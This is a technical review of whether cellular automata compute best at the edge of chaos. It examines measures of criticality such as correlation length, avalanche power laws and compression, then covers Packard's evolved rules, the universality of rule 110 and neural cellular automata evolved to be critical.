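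Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model exactly in 1944. Bhattacharjee and Khare's *Fifty Years of the Exact Solution of the Two-Dimensional Ising Model* gives the critical temperature from his solution as 2.269185, in units set by the coupling strength between spins. In the solution, ξ grows as 1/|T − T_c| near that point, so halving the distance to the critical temperature doubles the correlation length. At the critical temperature, ξ is infinite and the correlation follows a power law, C(r) ∝ r^(−1/4), instead of an exponential. The correlation at distance 16 is then half that at distance 1, whereas with ξ = 2.9 it would be about a two-hundredth. At distance 256 it is a quarter of its value at distance 1.

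A finite grid has no true phase transition. The correlation length cannot exceed the size of the grid, and a peak that would be infinite on an infinite grid is rounded and shifted to a slightly different temperature. The shift is proportional to L^(−1/ν), where L is the width of the grid and ν is 1 for this model, so doubling the width halves it. *The Hobbyhorse of Magnetic Systems* (Ibarra-García-Padilla, Poveda-Cuevas and Malanche-Flores, 2016) explains the standard remedy, which is to measure several widths and extrapolate to infinite size. This gave a critical temperature of 2.269 ± 0.002. The paper also fits C(r) at the critical temperature on a 128 × 128 grid, using a power law multiplied by an exponential. The decay length of the exponential should have been infinite, but the fit gave 109 cells, close to the width of the grid.

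A single small grid gives a less accurate estimate. In *Critically Pre-Trained Neural Cellular Automata as Robot Controllers*, Guichard (2024) fitted ξ over a range of temperatures and found that it peaked at about 2.18, some 4% below the exact critical temperature. He still preferred ξ as a sign of criticality to the time a lattice takes to settle, which becomes impractically long near the transition, and to the distribution of cluster sizes, which requires very large lattices.

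Guichard's pre-training aims to increase ξ, but ξ can also be large in a system that is nowhere near a phase transition. Suppose every cell copies the same signal, a fresh coin toss at each step. Any two cells always agree, at any distance, while their common state varies over time. Guichard's formula divides the covariance over time by the size of the fluctuations, so it gives a correlation of 1 everywhere. The fitted line is flat and ξ is infinite. Yet flipping a cell has no lasting effect, because the cell copies the signal again at the next step.

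Strictly local updates can also produce a large correlation length ξ without a transition. Under rule 240 each cell copies its left neighbour, so a signal fed in at the left end travels right. If the signal is 0 or 1 and switches with probability q at each step, two cells r places apart hold its values from r steps apart, so their correlation is (1 − 2q)ʳ and ξ is about 1/(2q). With q = 0.001 that is 500 cells, and with q = 0.0001 it is 5,000. The rule is the same in both cases, and ξ differs only because the input changes more slowly in the second. A large ξ shows that information travels far, but to show a transition an experimenter would also have to vary a parameter of the system, find a peak in ξ, and check that the peak grows with lattice size.

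### Avalanches and power laws

Criticality should also appear in the sizes of events, since a critical system has clusters on every scale. In an automaton, an avalanche is a connected cluster of cells in the same state across space and time. Pontes-Filho and colleagues count cells as connected if they are at most one place and one time step apart. *Assessing the robustness of critical behavior in stochastic cellular automata* (2022) measures each avalanche's area (the number of active sites in the cluster), size (the number of different cells that take part) and duration (the number of steps it lasts).

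In the three rows that rule 110 produced on the ring of eight cells (00010011, 00110111 and 01111101), all the 1s are connected, so they form a single avalanche. Its area is 3 + 5 + 6 = 14. Its size is 7, because every cell except cell 1 takes part. Its duration is 3, the length of the record.

Over a long run on a large lattice, the measurements form a distribution. Theory predicts that at a critical point this distribution is a power law, P(x) ∝ x^−α. With α = 2, an avalanche ten times larger is a hundred times rarer, whether the sizes compared are 10 and 100 or 1,000 and 10,000. An exponential distribution has a typical scale, and events much larger than that scale almost never occur.

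On a graph with logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, and for a long time researchers fitted a line to the histogram and took a good fit as evidence. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed how badly this can go. From 10,000 whole numbers drawn from a power law with exponent 2.5, a line fitted to the histogram gave an exponent of 1.5. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.49. For continuous data the estimate is

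α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min),

where the n values xᵢ are those at or above x_min, the point at which the power law begins.

Their test starts by choosing the x_min that minimizes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve. It then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, refits each one, and measures its distance from its own fit. The p-value is the fraction of artificial sets that fit worse than the real data. The test rejects the power law if p is 0.1 or less. Finally, a likelihood-ratio test checks whether another distribution, such as a log-normal or an exponential, fits the data better.

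A high p-value here counts in favor of the power-law hypothesis, the reverse of the usual convention, but it means only that the data have not ruled out a power law. With 100 observations, samples from log-normal and exponential distributions also passed the test on average, and failed only as the samples grew. Pontes-Filho and colleagues applied a version of this test to their evolved automaton, with 1,000 artificial data sets and x_min fixed at 1, so that the power law had to hold over the whole range.

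Even a genuine power law need not come from a critical system. Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, simulated a network of spiking neurons that fired in irregular bursts separated by silence. Neuroscientists call these bursts avalanches and measure their size in spikes. The network was well away from any transition and recovered from disturbances within milliseconds. Its avalanche sizes and durations nevertheless followed power laws with exponents of 1.42 and 2.11, close to the theoretical 1.5 and 2, and both passed the goodness-of-fit test with p-values of about 0.99. Replacing the neurons with independent random units gave the same statistics.

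One further check did separate this network from a critical one. At criticality, the average size of an avalanche should grow as its duration raised to the power γ, with

γ = (duration exponent − 1) / (size exponent − 1).

The two exponents predict γ = 1.11/0.42 ≈ 2.64, but the measured value was 1.50. Separate power-law fits to avalanche data are therefore weak evidence of criticality unless the exponents also predict the measured γ.

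### Two transitions in one network

If avalanches and damage spreading measured the same thing, their thresholds would coincide. Kanders and Stoop (2016) tested this in *Is cortical criticality unique?* by strengthening the connections in a network of 128 model neurons. Weak connections produced small avalanches with an exponential distribution, strong ones produced an excess of very large avalanches, and an intermediate strength produced power laws. The exponents at the intermediate strength also satisfied the relation that Touboul and Destexhe's network did not satisfy, since 1.93/1.41 ≈ 1.37, which matches the measured value.

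The largest Lyapunov exponent was positive at all three connection strengths, at 17.8 per second for the weak and critical networks and 16.4 for the strong one, so the network was chaotic throughout its avalanche transition. If that transition had coincided with the onset of chaos, the exponent would have been negative with weak connections, zero at the critical strength and positive with strong ones. The chaos came from a single neuron that fired by itself and was chaotic even in isolation. Kanders and Stoop noted that the earlier studies in which the two transitions coincided had used simpler units with no dynamics of their own. The cells of an elementary automaton also fit that description.

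In other models the thresholds lie close together. *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports avalanche sizes that followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude in a model of interacting agents. Each update triggered one more on average when the model's control parameter was 0.28, and the damage-spreading threshold was at 0.304. *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) offers a way to reconcile the two results. Avalanches without a typical scale can arise when a single pattern of activity, in which the whole network rises and falls together, is about to become unstable. Many patterns can also be near instability at once, and if they include this collective pattern, the network is critical in both senses.

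### Compression

The gzip ratio that Lee and colleagues relied on is compressed size divided by raw size, and it takes the least computation of the four measures. The program gzip replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies and gives common symbols shorter codes. A blank grid shrinks to almost nothing, and a periodic one to little more. The ratio also depends on how the cells are stored, so comparisons need a single format. Random bits packed eight to a byte don't shrink, and their ratio is about 1. The same bits written as the characters 0 and 1 take eight times the space before compression, and their ratio can fall towards an eighth.

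Random noise has the highest ratio, so the measure rises from order to disorder without a peak at the boundary. In the Ising model, entropy, which sets the limit on compression, also rises with temperature without peaking, and it rises fastest at the critical temperature of 2.269.

An intermediate compression ratio does not prove that a grid has complex structure, since a grid that is half blank and half random has a ratio of about 0.5. Data with a high ratio can also have a simple source. Rule 90 started from a random row produces rows that gzip compresses no better than random data, although the first row and the eight-bit rule table determine all later rows. Compression is useful for discarding runs that are blank or pure noise, but locating a transition requires a measurement that changes in a distinctive way at the transition.

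| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Misleading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage spreading and Λ | Whether small changes die, persist or spread | Whether the future has a shortcut, and whether anything complex happens at Λ = 0 | Rule 90 spreads damage at full speed but is easy to predict, and rule 204 has Λ = 0 but is frozen |
| Correlation length ξ | How far apart cells can be and still have related states | Whether the relation comes from a transition or from a shared input | A lattice that copies one signal to every cell |
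| Avalanche distributions | Whether events lack a typical size | What produced the power law | Independent random units with power-law avalanches |
| Gzip ratio | How much literal repetition the data contain | The boundary between order and chaos, and rules that generate random-looking data | Noise, which scores highest |

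## Does computation require the edge of chaos?

Langton's hypothesis links how an automaton behaves to what it can compute. Computing requires storing, transmitting and modifying information, and Langton held that order prevents transmission and chaos prevents storage. On this view, systems that can compute must lie at the boundary between order and chaos, and an evolutionary process that selects for them will find them there.

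Whether computation requires the edge of chaos depends on what counts as computation. Mitchell and colleagues, like Langton, distinguished performing a task from being universal, which means being able to run any program given the right starting pattern. They also counted as computation the storing, moving and combining of information on typical starting rows, whether or not the result is useful. Langton measured behavior on typical rows but drew conclusions about universality, and the best-known test of his hypothesis used a task.

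Universal computation most clearly requires storage, transmission and modification of information, because a program may have to keep a value for any length of time and send it any distance. A single task may need much less. For example, rule 232, the majority rule, deletes an isolated 1 from a row of 0s in one step, using only adjacent cells.

### Order and transmission

Under Rule 240, each cell copies its left neighbour. The rule carries a message any distance without error, yet it is not chaotic, since a flipped cell remains a single flipped cell. Order alone therefore doesn't prevent transmission. However, Rule 240 can't modify information, because its signals all travel at the same speed and never meet.

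Delvenne, Kürka and Blondel, in *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, proved a more careful version of the premise. They call a system universal if it is as hard as the halting problem to decide whether a starting configuration, fixed only on a finite region, can be filled in so that it leads to a given observable outcome. A universal system must have at least one sensitive configuration, in which changes arbitrarily far from a region can eventually alter what happens inside it. This excludes rules 0, 4 and 204, where a cell's future depends only on a few nearby cells. Rule 240 has sensitive configurations but is not universal, so sensitivity is necessary but not sufficient.

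### Chaos and memory

The premise that chaos destroys storage is weaker. Suppose each cell holds two bits, and the first bits follow rule 110 while the second bits follow rule 90. Flipping any second bit causes damage that spreads at full speed forever. λ is 11/16 or 13/16, depending on which of the four states counts as quiescent, and these values lie on either side of the most mixed value, 3/4. Yet the second bits never affect the first bits, which still run rule 110, a universal rule.

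A defender of the premise can reply that the rule 110 layer does the computing and the other layer is just noise beside it. That is fair, but it means that spreading damage and a well-mixed rule table do not prevent computation. The argument holds only if the chaos reaches the stored information.

Some chaotic rules also keep a kind of memory. Rule 18 outputs 1 only for the neighbourhoods 100 and 001. Suppose every second cell of a region is 0 and the cells between them hold arbitrary values. A 0 between values a and b becomes 1 exactly when a and b differ, and every cell with 0s on both sides becomes 0. The next row therefore has the same arrangement, shifted by one cell. If a region with its 0s on even cells borders one with its 0s on odd cells, the border must persist until it meets another border, although both sides look random. Mitchell and colleagues cite a method that James Hanson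 and James Crutchfield developed for filtering out such regions, which sometimes uncovers moving structures like those of class IV. They thought it conceivable that a seemingly chaotic automaton could conceal a universal computer.

Delvenne and colleagues constructed a universal system that is chaotic under Robert Devaney's definition, which requires periodic trajectories arbitrarily close to every point and trajectories that lead from any region of the system to any other. Their system consists of infinite sequences of 0s, 1s and a separator symbol, and each step shifts the whole sequence by one place. After a run of n 1s and then a run of 0s, they allow another 1 only if the 0s outnumber the steps that a universal Turing machine takes to halt on input n. Deciding whether that later 1 can ever appear before the next separator is therefore the halting problem. The separator lets any permitted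 stretch follow any other, which makes the system chaotic.

All the computing in this example comes from the list of forbidden sequences, and the motion itself is trivial. The example is also not a cellular automaton, and Delvenne and colleagues knew of no universal cellular automaton that was chaotic in the same sense. They did suggest why chaos often seems to exclude computation. Many standard chaotic systems have the shadowing property: a trajectory computed with a small error at every step stays close to some exact trajectory. They proved that no system with this property is universal, and proposed "edge of shadowing property" as a more accurate name than "edge of chaos".

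### Packard's evolved rules

The online notebook *The Edge of Chaos* distinguishes two versions of the evolutionary step. Either natural selection favours systems near the edge, or systems have an inherent drive towards it. Norman Packard tested the first version in 1988 with a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search.

As Mitchell and colleagues describe the experiment, Packard used rows of two-state cells with a seven-cell neighbourhood, so each rule was a string of 128 output bits. The task was density classification, in which the whole row should end at 1 if more than half the cells start at 1, and at 0 if fewer than half do. Each cell's update depends on only seven cells, and the 1s may be anywhere, so information has to cross the row. A machine reading the row from one end would need a running tally, whose length in bits grows with the logarithm of the row's length.

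Packard began with rules spread evenly over λ from 0 to 1. He ran each one on random starting rows of every density and scored it by the average fraction of cells that ended in the correct state. In each generation he discarded the lowest-scoring rules and replaced them with new rules made by splicing two survivors and flipping a few bits at random.

After 100 generations, the rules from several runs clustered around λ = 0.23 and λ = 0.83, close to the two ends of the chaotic range on Packard's curve of how fast small changes spread. He concluded that when a task demands complex computation, evolution tends to select rules near the transition to chaos.

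### A rule that was already good at the task

Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had published a rule in 1978 that does well at density classification, although they designed it for research on reliable computation. Under the Gács–Kurdyumov–Levin (GKL) rule, a cell holding 0 takes the majority state among itself, its left neighbour and the cell three places to its left. A cell holding 1 does the same to its right. Five 1s in a blank row then develop like this:

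| Step | Cells 1 to 11 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 6 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 7 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

The block turns into a checkerboard that moves right and disappears. A block of five 0s in a row of 1s disappears the same way, moving left. On a random row, the rule settles small regions first. Where nearby 0s and 1s are almost equal in number, checkerboards and sharp boundaries remain and carry information across longer distances.

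Mitchell and colleagues found that the rule gave the right answer about 98% of the time on rings of 149 cells, with starting densities spread evenly from 0 to 1. It failed on about 30% of starting rows with densities close to one half, though the range of densities with errors narrowed on longer rings.

The GKL rule has λ = 1/2. Exchanging 0 with 1 and left with right leaves the rule unchanged, and this pairs each of the 128 neighbourhoods with a different one that has the opposite output, so 64 outputs are 1. Typical rules are chaotic over a range of λ centred on 1/2, but GKL isn't. Its rows usually settle into all 0s or all 1s, which took up to about 320 steps in tests on 149 cells. So a rule can transmit information across the whole ring even if it ends in a completely ordered state.

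Mitchell and colleagues argued that any rule that does this task well should have λ near 1/2. In a random row with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, all 128 neighbourhoods are equally common, so the expected fraction of 1s after one step is λ. A rule with λ = 0.23 therefore turns a row with just over half 1s into one with roughly 23% 1s. It would then have to take that row to all 1s, while taking rows that start with 23% 1s to all 0s. This isn't a strict proof, because the arrangement of the remaining 1s could in principle preserve the answer. But it does show a flaw in the experiment, because a task with a threshold other than one half would favour a different λ. Density classification is therefore weak evidence of where capable rules lie in general.

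### The 1993 re-examination

Mitchell and colleagues repeated the evolutionary experiment. They could not obtain all of Packard's settings, so they chose reasonable values and checked that small variations didn't change the outcome. They started with 100 rules, with λ again spread evenly. In each generation they ran every rule on 300 new starting rows of 149 cells, exactly half of them above the threshold. If slightly more than half had been above it, rules that turn everything to 1 would have gained an early advantage that could last for many generations. They also varied the length of the runs at random, because rules that alternated between all 0s and all 1s could otherwise evolve to show the right answer when the run ended. They kept the 50 best rules unchanged and made 50 new ones by splicing and an average of 3.8 random bit flips.

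After 100 generations, none of the 30 runs had rules near 0.23 or 0.83. The rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, with each run's rules on only one side of 1/2.

A population can end up close to λ = 1/2 without selection. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced selection with random choice, the population still drifted to 1/2 within about ten generations, because far more rule tables have λ near 1/2 than far from it. A table filled by coin flips has an average λ of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.044, so 0.23 is six standard deviations below the average. At λ = 0.23, a random bit flip is also more than three times as likely to raise λ as to lower it.

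Selection did account for the two peaks, which began to form around generation 35. Some of the evolved rules used a shortcut: they turned most rows to 0s but expanded any sufficiently large block of 1s, because such a block is more likely when 1s are in the majority. Others did the reverse. Rules that expand blocks of 1s must avoid creating those blocks themselves, which is easier if their tables contain more 0s than 1s. The fraction of 1s in their tables therefore ended up below 1/2, while for the reverse rules it ended up above 1/2.

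The shortcut scored about 0.95, against 0.98 for the GKL rule, but its success depended on the length of the row. One evolved rule expanded any large enough block of 0s. On rings of 599 and 999 cells, it turned almost every row with slightly more 1s than 0s into all 0s, because a row that long nearly always contains such a block by chance.

Mitchell and colleagues could not establish why Packard's rules had clustered elsewhere. Packard had penalised new rules that were too similar to existing ones, but when they added a similar scheme in 20 further runs, the rules clustered in almost the same places as before. Packard had also told them that he regularly added new random rules at various values of λ and used a much higher mutation rate, and they suspected that this had stopped his population from converging. Mutation alone would not hold rules at λ = 0.23, since it pulls them towards 1/2,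 but regularly adding new rules at other values could. Packard's report did not give fitness at each λ, so it is unclear whether the rules in his two clusters were any good at the task.

The re-examination removed the main experimental support for the idea that evolution finds the edge of chaos in cellular automata, but it left open whether evolution does so in other systems. *Evolution of Neural Dynamics in an Ecological Model* (2018) reports that natural selection pushed the neural networks of simulated animals towards the edge of chaos during part of a run. But those networks started out simple, so any increase in their activity would have moved them in that direction. A comparison without selection is therefore as important there as it was for λ.

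### How rule 110 computes

Langton was thinking mostly of universal computation, and rule 110 is one striking success for the edge-of-chaos view. By 1985, Wolfram suspected that the rule was universal because of its class IV behaviour. His assistant Matthew Cook found the main elements of a proof in 1994 and published the full proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004).

Cook showed that rule 110 can imitate any member of a family of simpler machines that includes universal ones. These are cyclic tag systems. Such a system has a tape of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of strings, or appendants, which it goes through in order and then repeats. At each step it removes the first symbol on the tape. If that symbol was 1, it adds the current appendant to the end of the tape, and if it was 0, it adds nothing. Either way it moves on to the next appendant. With the appendants 111 and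 0 and a starting tape of 1, it runs as follows:

| Step | Symbol removed | Current appendant | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 110 |
| 3 | 1 | 111 | 10111 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 01110 |
| 5 | 0 | 111 | 1110 |

Rule 110 computes with gliders, the localised structures typical of class IV, on a background that repeats every 14 cells. Groups of stationary gliders represent the tape. According to Wolfram Science's *The Rule 110 Cellular Automaton*, the two symbols consist of the same four gliders and differ only in the spacing between them.

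Streams of gliders carry the appendants in from the right, in order. The front of each stream hits the first tape symbol and destroys it. If the symbol was 1, the collision lets the appendant through as a set of moving symbols. If it was 0, the debris destroys the appendant. Other gliders, called ossifiers, arrive from the left and turn the moving symbols into stationary ones at the far end of the tape.

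Rule 110 stores information in stationary gliders, transmits it with moving gliders and modifies it through collisions. The imitation is also reasonably fast, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) gives the slowdown as polynomial. Cook's later paper, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009), cites a proof by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Rule 110 is therefore very unlikely to have a parallel shortcut like rule 90's.

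The proof requires a starting row in which the tape sits between two different patterns that repeat forever, one supplying the appendants and the other the ossifiers. Esolang's *Rule 110*, an entry in a wiki on unusual programming languages, notes that no one knows whether the rule is universal when it starts from a finite pattern. When the rule starts from a random row, gliders form and collide, but nothing arranges them into a tape.

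The result shows that at least one elementary class IV rule is universal. It provides no evidence against universality in class III, where gliders might be absent or just harder to see. Wolfram had speculated that all class IV rules are universal, but Mitchell and colleagues considered this impossible to verify, because the class has no precise definition and proving universality for even one rule is so hard. They added that universality has little practical value, since running a face recogniser on a computer built inside the Game of Life would be hopelessly inefficient.

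### Gliders among the neighbours of the Game of Life

The proofs that rule 110 and the Game of Life are universal both rely on gliders, so one way to test the hypothesis is to ask where rules with gliders lie. Magnier, Lattaud and Heudin (1997), in *Complexity Classes in the Two-dimensional Life Cellular Automata Subspace*, did this for 1,296 relatives of the Game of Life. They labelled each rule with four digits, which give the smallest and largest numbers of live neighbours with which a live cell survives, then the smallest and largest with which a dead cell comes to life. The Game of Life is rule 2333. They ran every rule on a 64 × 64 grid at four starting densities and sorted the results by eye.

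Magnier and colleagues concluded that λ does not predict whether a rule in this family is chaotic, although it is a better guide to whether patterns grow. Rule 1111 gives a live cell in only 16 of its 512 table entries, so λ is 0.03, yet they classed it as fully chaotic. Under this rule, a single live neighbour is enough for a birth, so isolated cells keep spreading. Rule 3445 has λ = 0.49, close to the most mixed value for two states (0.5), but its patterns die out.

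Magnier and colleagues searched for gliders by running every possible pattern in a 4 × 5 rectangle, about a million, for ten steps under each rule. A pattern counted as a glider if it reappeared in a different place. They found 18 gliders, all in rules where the minimum for a birth was two or three live neighbours. With a minimum of two, even small patterns grew forever, so the still and blinking structures needed for memory rarely arose. The team therefore dismissed these rules as candidates for universality.

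With a minimum of three, the rules with gliders lay close to a boundary between chaotic and orderly rules on the four-dimensional map. They also lay close to a second boundary, between patterns that grow without limit and patterns that stop growing, which Langton had not predicted. Magnier and colleagues considered these results partial confirmation of his hypothesis.

This is fairly weak confirmation. Each rule on the map can have up to eight neighbours that differ by one in a single digit, and they did not report how many rules without gliders lie equally close to the boundary. Their search would also have missed larger or slower gliders. A glider is only one of the parts needed for universality, and the proof for the Game of Life also needs collisions that act as logic gates and patterns that emit gliders.

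### The weaker claim that survives

The GKL rule is a counterexample to the claim that every rule capable of complex computation lies near a critical value of λ, and Packard's result cannot support the claim that evolution reliably moves rules there. The boundary between order and chaos is still a sensible place to look for rules that can support universal computation, provided the researcher locates it by how the automata behave and not by λ. A system where every change stays confined cannot be universal, and the best-understood universal automata, rule 110 and the Game of Life, work through gliders that move among stable structures. Rules near the Game of Life that have small gliders are also found close to chaotic rules. However, a rule at the boundary is not necessarily universal, and Delvenne and colleagues' example shows that, at least outside cellular automata, a universal system can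 be fully chaotic.

Work outside cellular automata also supports a link between transitions and memory. In *Computation at the Onset of Chaos*, James Crutchfield and Karl Young (1990) studied systems that reach chaos by repeatedly doubling the length of their cycle as a parameter rises. They modelled the output with finite machines that pass from state to state. A cycle of length eight needs eight states, since the machine must keep track of its position, while a series of fair coin tosses needs only one. At the transition to chaos, the number of states grew without limit. The transition is therefore special in how much memory it takes to describe the system's behaviour, but this does not show that the system would do anything useful with an ordinary input. Testing that requires a task and a trained readout, as in the reservoir experiments.

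## Neural cellular automata evolved to be critical

Testing whether criticality helps with a task requires starting with a critical automaton. Packard selected rules for their performance and then checked whether they lay near the edge of chaos. Sidney Pontes-Filho and several co-workers instead selected automata whose avalanches follow power laws, then tried them on tasks.

### Evolving a table of probabilities

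The work started with elementary automata whose rules involve chance. Pontes-Filho, Lind and colleagues (2020), in *A neuro-inspired general framework for the evolution of stochastic dynamical systems*, gave each of the eight neighbourhoods its own probability of producing a 1. The ordinary elementary rules are the special cases in which every probability is 0 or 1. A genetic algorithm bred populations of 40 such rules for 100 generations, in five separate runs, and scored each rule on 1,000 cells over 1,000 steps. The top rule's score changed a great deal when they ran it again, so they chose the second best, which was stable over five test runs:

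| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

This study defined an avalanche's size as the number of adjacent cells in one row with the same state, and its duration as the number of consecutive steps for which one cell kept its state. Measuring size and duration separately for 0s and 1s gave four distributions. The two for 1s passed the goodness-of-fit test with p = 1.0, and the two for 0s failed with p = 0.0.

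The team counted a system as critical if at least one distribution passed, a lenient standard. They also evolved a random Boolean network, in which each cell takes its inputs from randomly chosen cells instead of its neighbours. They thought none of its distributions looked like a power law, yet one passed with an average p of 0.97.

In the chosen automaton, three 1s always produce a 1, so a row that fills with 1s never changes again. *Assessing the robustness of critical behavior in stochastic cellular automata* describes restarting the automaton from a random row whenever this happened and adding noise to the other probabilities at every step. At a noise level of 1, a probability of 0.41 typically varies between 0.20 and 0.65. Up to about that level, the fitted exponents barely changed, although the number of avalanches per run fell from about 12,000 to 4,000. The p-values in the sample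 runs were 1.0 both with and without noise.

The statistics therefore don't depend on the exact probabilities. But the noise varied six probabilities at once around the same central values, so it could not show whether the rule is between two phases.

Randomness also makes a reservoir work less well, because the same input leads to different states each time. In *Critical Neural Cellular Automata*, a 2023 workshop abstract, Pontes-Filho, Nichele and Lepperød gave this as the reason the stochastic automaton had not worked well as a reservoir, and they switched to a deterministic neural rule. Their 2025 paper is the full study.

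### Scoring a neural rule

The neural cellular automaton in that study is a ring of cells with five binary channels each. A first layer of 30 units takes the 15 bits held by a cell and its two neighbours as input, and a second layer of 30 units connects it to five output units. Each output unit produces a 1 if its total is positive and a 0 otherwise. The network has 1,565 weights and biases.

Pontes-Filho and colleagues searched for good weights with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. In each generation, it samples 96 candidate sets of weights from a distribution centred on its current best estimate, scores them, moves the centre towards the better ones, and stretches the distribution in the directions that helped. The run that produced the selected rule lasted 110 generations, so it tested 10,560 rules.

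To score a candidate, the program sets the first channel of 1,000 cells at random and the other four channels to 0, runs the automaton for 1,000 steps, and keeps only the first channel. It finds every connected cluster of 0s and every connected cluster of 1s in the resulting picture of a million cells, and records the size, duration and area of each. This gives six distributions. On logarithmic axes, it then fits a straight line to the first ten bins of each one. If any distribution has five or fewer non-empty bins among those ten, the candidate scores zero. Otherwise its score is

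S = R² + D² + B + U,

with a fifth term, L, added if this sum is above 3.0. Each term runs from 0 to 1. For the selected rule they came out as follows:

| Term | What raises it | Value | Added to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Distributions close to a straight line on logarithmic axes | 0.691 | 0.477 |
| D | A small Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the fitted power law | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| B | Avalanches of many different magnitudes, leaving few empty bins | 0.560 | 0.560 |
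| U | Few repeated states during the run | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| L | A power law that fits better than an exponential | Not calculated | 0 |

The total is 2.97. The printed formulas contain two errors. The formula for D omits a minus sign that is in the 2020 version, and without that sign D could not be below 1. The smoothing constant given for R would cap R at about 0.50, below the reported 0.691.

R, D, B and L each summarise six distributions in one number. The formula averages the three values for 0s and the three for 1s, then weights the better of these averages by 0.9 and the average of all six by 0.1. A rule can therefore score well with power laws in only one of the two states. Suppose the distances from a power law average 0.02 for the 1s and a very poor 0.30 for the 0s. The weighted distance is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.034, and D² is 0.93, compared with 0.96 if both states had averaged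 0.02.

### Six perfect p-values

The score does not guarantee power laws in both states, so the researchers ran a separate goodness-of-fit test after evolution. They had to repeat the evolution a few times before a rule passed on all six distributions, with a p-value of 1.0 on each.

That result is suspiciously good. It means the avalanches lay closer to the fitted power law than essentially all of the 1,000 artificial data sets drawn from that law. If the avalanches followed a power law and the test treated the real and artificial data the same way, p would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and six values of 1.0 would be very unusual.

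One possible cause is sample size. Clauset and colleagues generate artificial sets with as many observations as the real data, whereas Pontes-Filho and colleagues fixed theirs at 10,000. Smaller samples deviate more from the distribution they come from, so a long record can deviate systematically from a power law and still fit it better than the artificial sets do. For example, if the cumulative distribution of 100,000 avalanches deviates by a maximum of 0.006 from a continuous power law with a known exponent, artificial sets of the same size would give a p of about 0.002, clearly rejecting the power law, while sets of 10,000 would give about 0.86. How far this affected the 2025 result depends on how many avalanches the record contained.

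The test can reject distributions, as it did for the 0s in 2020, so passing it is informative. But a pass rules out only large departures from a power law, which is weaker evidence than the value 1.0 suggests.

The researchers included the term L to compare the power law with an exponential. Because L is slow to calculate, the program did so only for scores above 3.0. The selected rule, the only automaton that the study presents as critical, scored just below that, so the comparison was never made for it.

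The score also left out four of the five channels. When the researchers looked at those, every channel but one had a power law in at least one state. The hidden channels also affect how to interpret an avalanche, because they can carry activity that the first channel doesn't show.

### Recovery from extreme starts

Evolution used starting rows with about equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Pontes-Filho and colleagues also ran the selected rule from rows that were 99% 0s and rows that were 99% 1s. In both cases the usual pattern returned after a short time. With 99% 1s, the 0s disappeared from the first channel and then came back, because other channels had kept a trace of them. From a row of all 0s or all 1s, the first channel filled with 1s and stayed that way.

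The failure on uniform rows isn't evidence against criticality, because every deterministic automaton of this kind fails on them. Each cell in such a row has the same neighbourhood, so a deterministic rule gives every cell the same new state, and the row stays uniform at all later steps.

Because the automaton recovers from nearly uniform rows, they suggest it may be self-organised, though they say this needs further analysis. They also point out that one disturbance is enough to keep it going, whereas a sandpile needs a steady supply of grains and the Game of Life needs repeated disturbances. Unlike this automaton, the 2020 one could get stuck.

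However, recovery is also common among automata that are not critical. Rule 30, which is chaotic, also turns a nearly blank row into its usual disordered pattern. The experiment shows that many different starting rows lead to the rule's typical behaviour, but whether that behaviour is critical still depends on the avalanche tests. Pontes-Filho and colleagues showed the recovery in pictures of the runs and did not report new avalanche tests for them. The case would be stronger with such tests and with evidence that the power laws survive changes to the weights, as the 2022 study showed for changes to the stochastic rule's probabilities.

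### Adding a conservation step

Getting all six distributions to pass took repeated attempts, so a design that made success more likely would be useful. Conserving some quantity might help, and *MaCE* (Papadopoulos and Guichard, 2025) proposes a general way to do this. It treats a cell's state as an amount of mass. The automaton's original rule now gives each cell an affinity instead of a new state. Every cell then divides its mass among itself and its neighbours, giving larger shares to cells with higher affinity. The total mass never changes, so a pattern can't die out or grow without limit.

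They applied the method to Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, and found moving, self-contained patterns in about 83% of 100 randomly generated versions. They identified the patterns by eye and gave no comparable count for ordinary Lenia, but the result fits their view that conservation makes interesting behaviour easier to find.

Zhang, Guichard and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Conservation as an Inductive Bias for Self-Organized Criticality in NCA Reservoirs*, added a step of this kind to the 2025 automaton. At each update the network first produces a raw number m for the visible channel of every cell. Cell j then donates to each cell i in its three-cell neighbourhood the amount

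m_j × exp(m_i) / Σ exp(m_k),

where the sum runs over that neighbourhood. Each cell collects what it receives, and the result becomes a 1 if it is positive and a 0 otherwise. The hidden channels skip this step, and it adds no weights.

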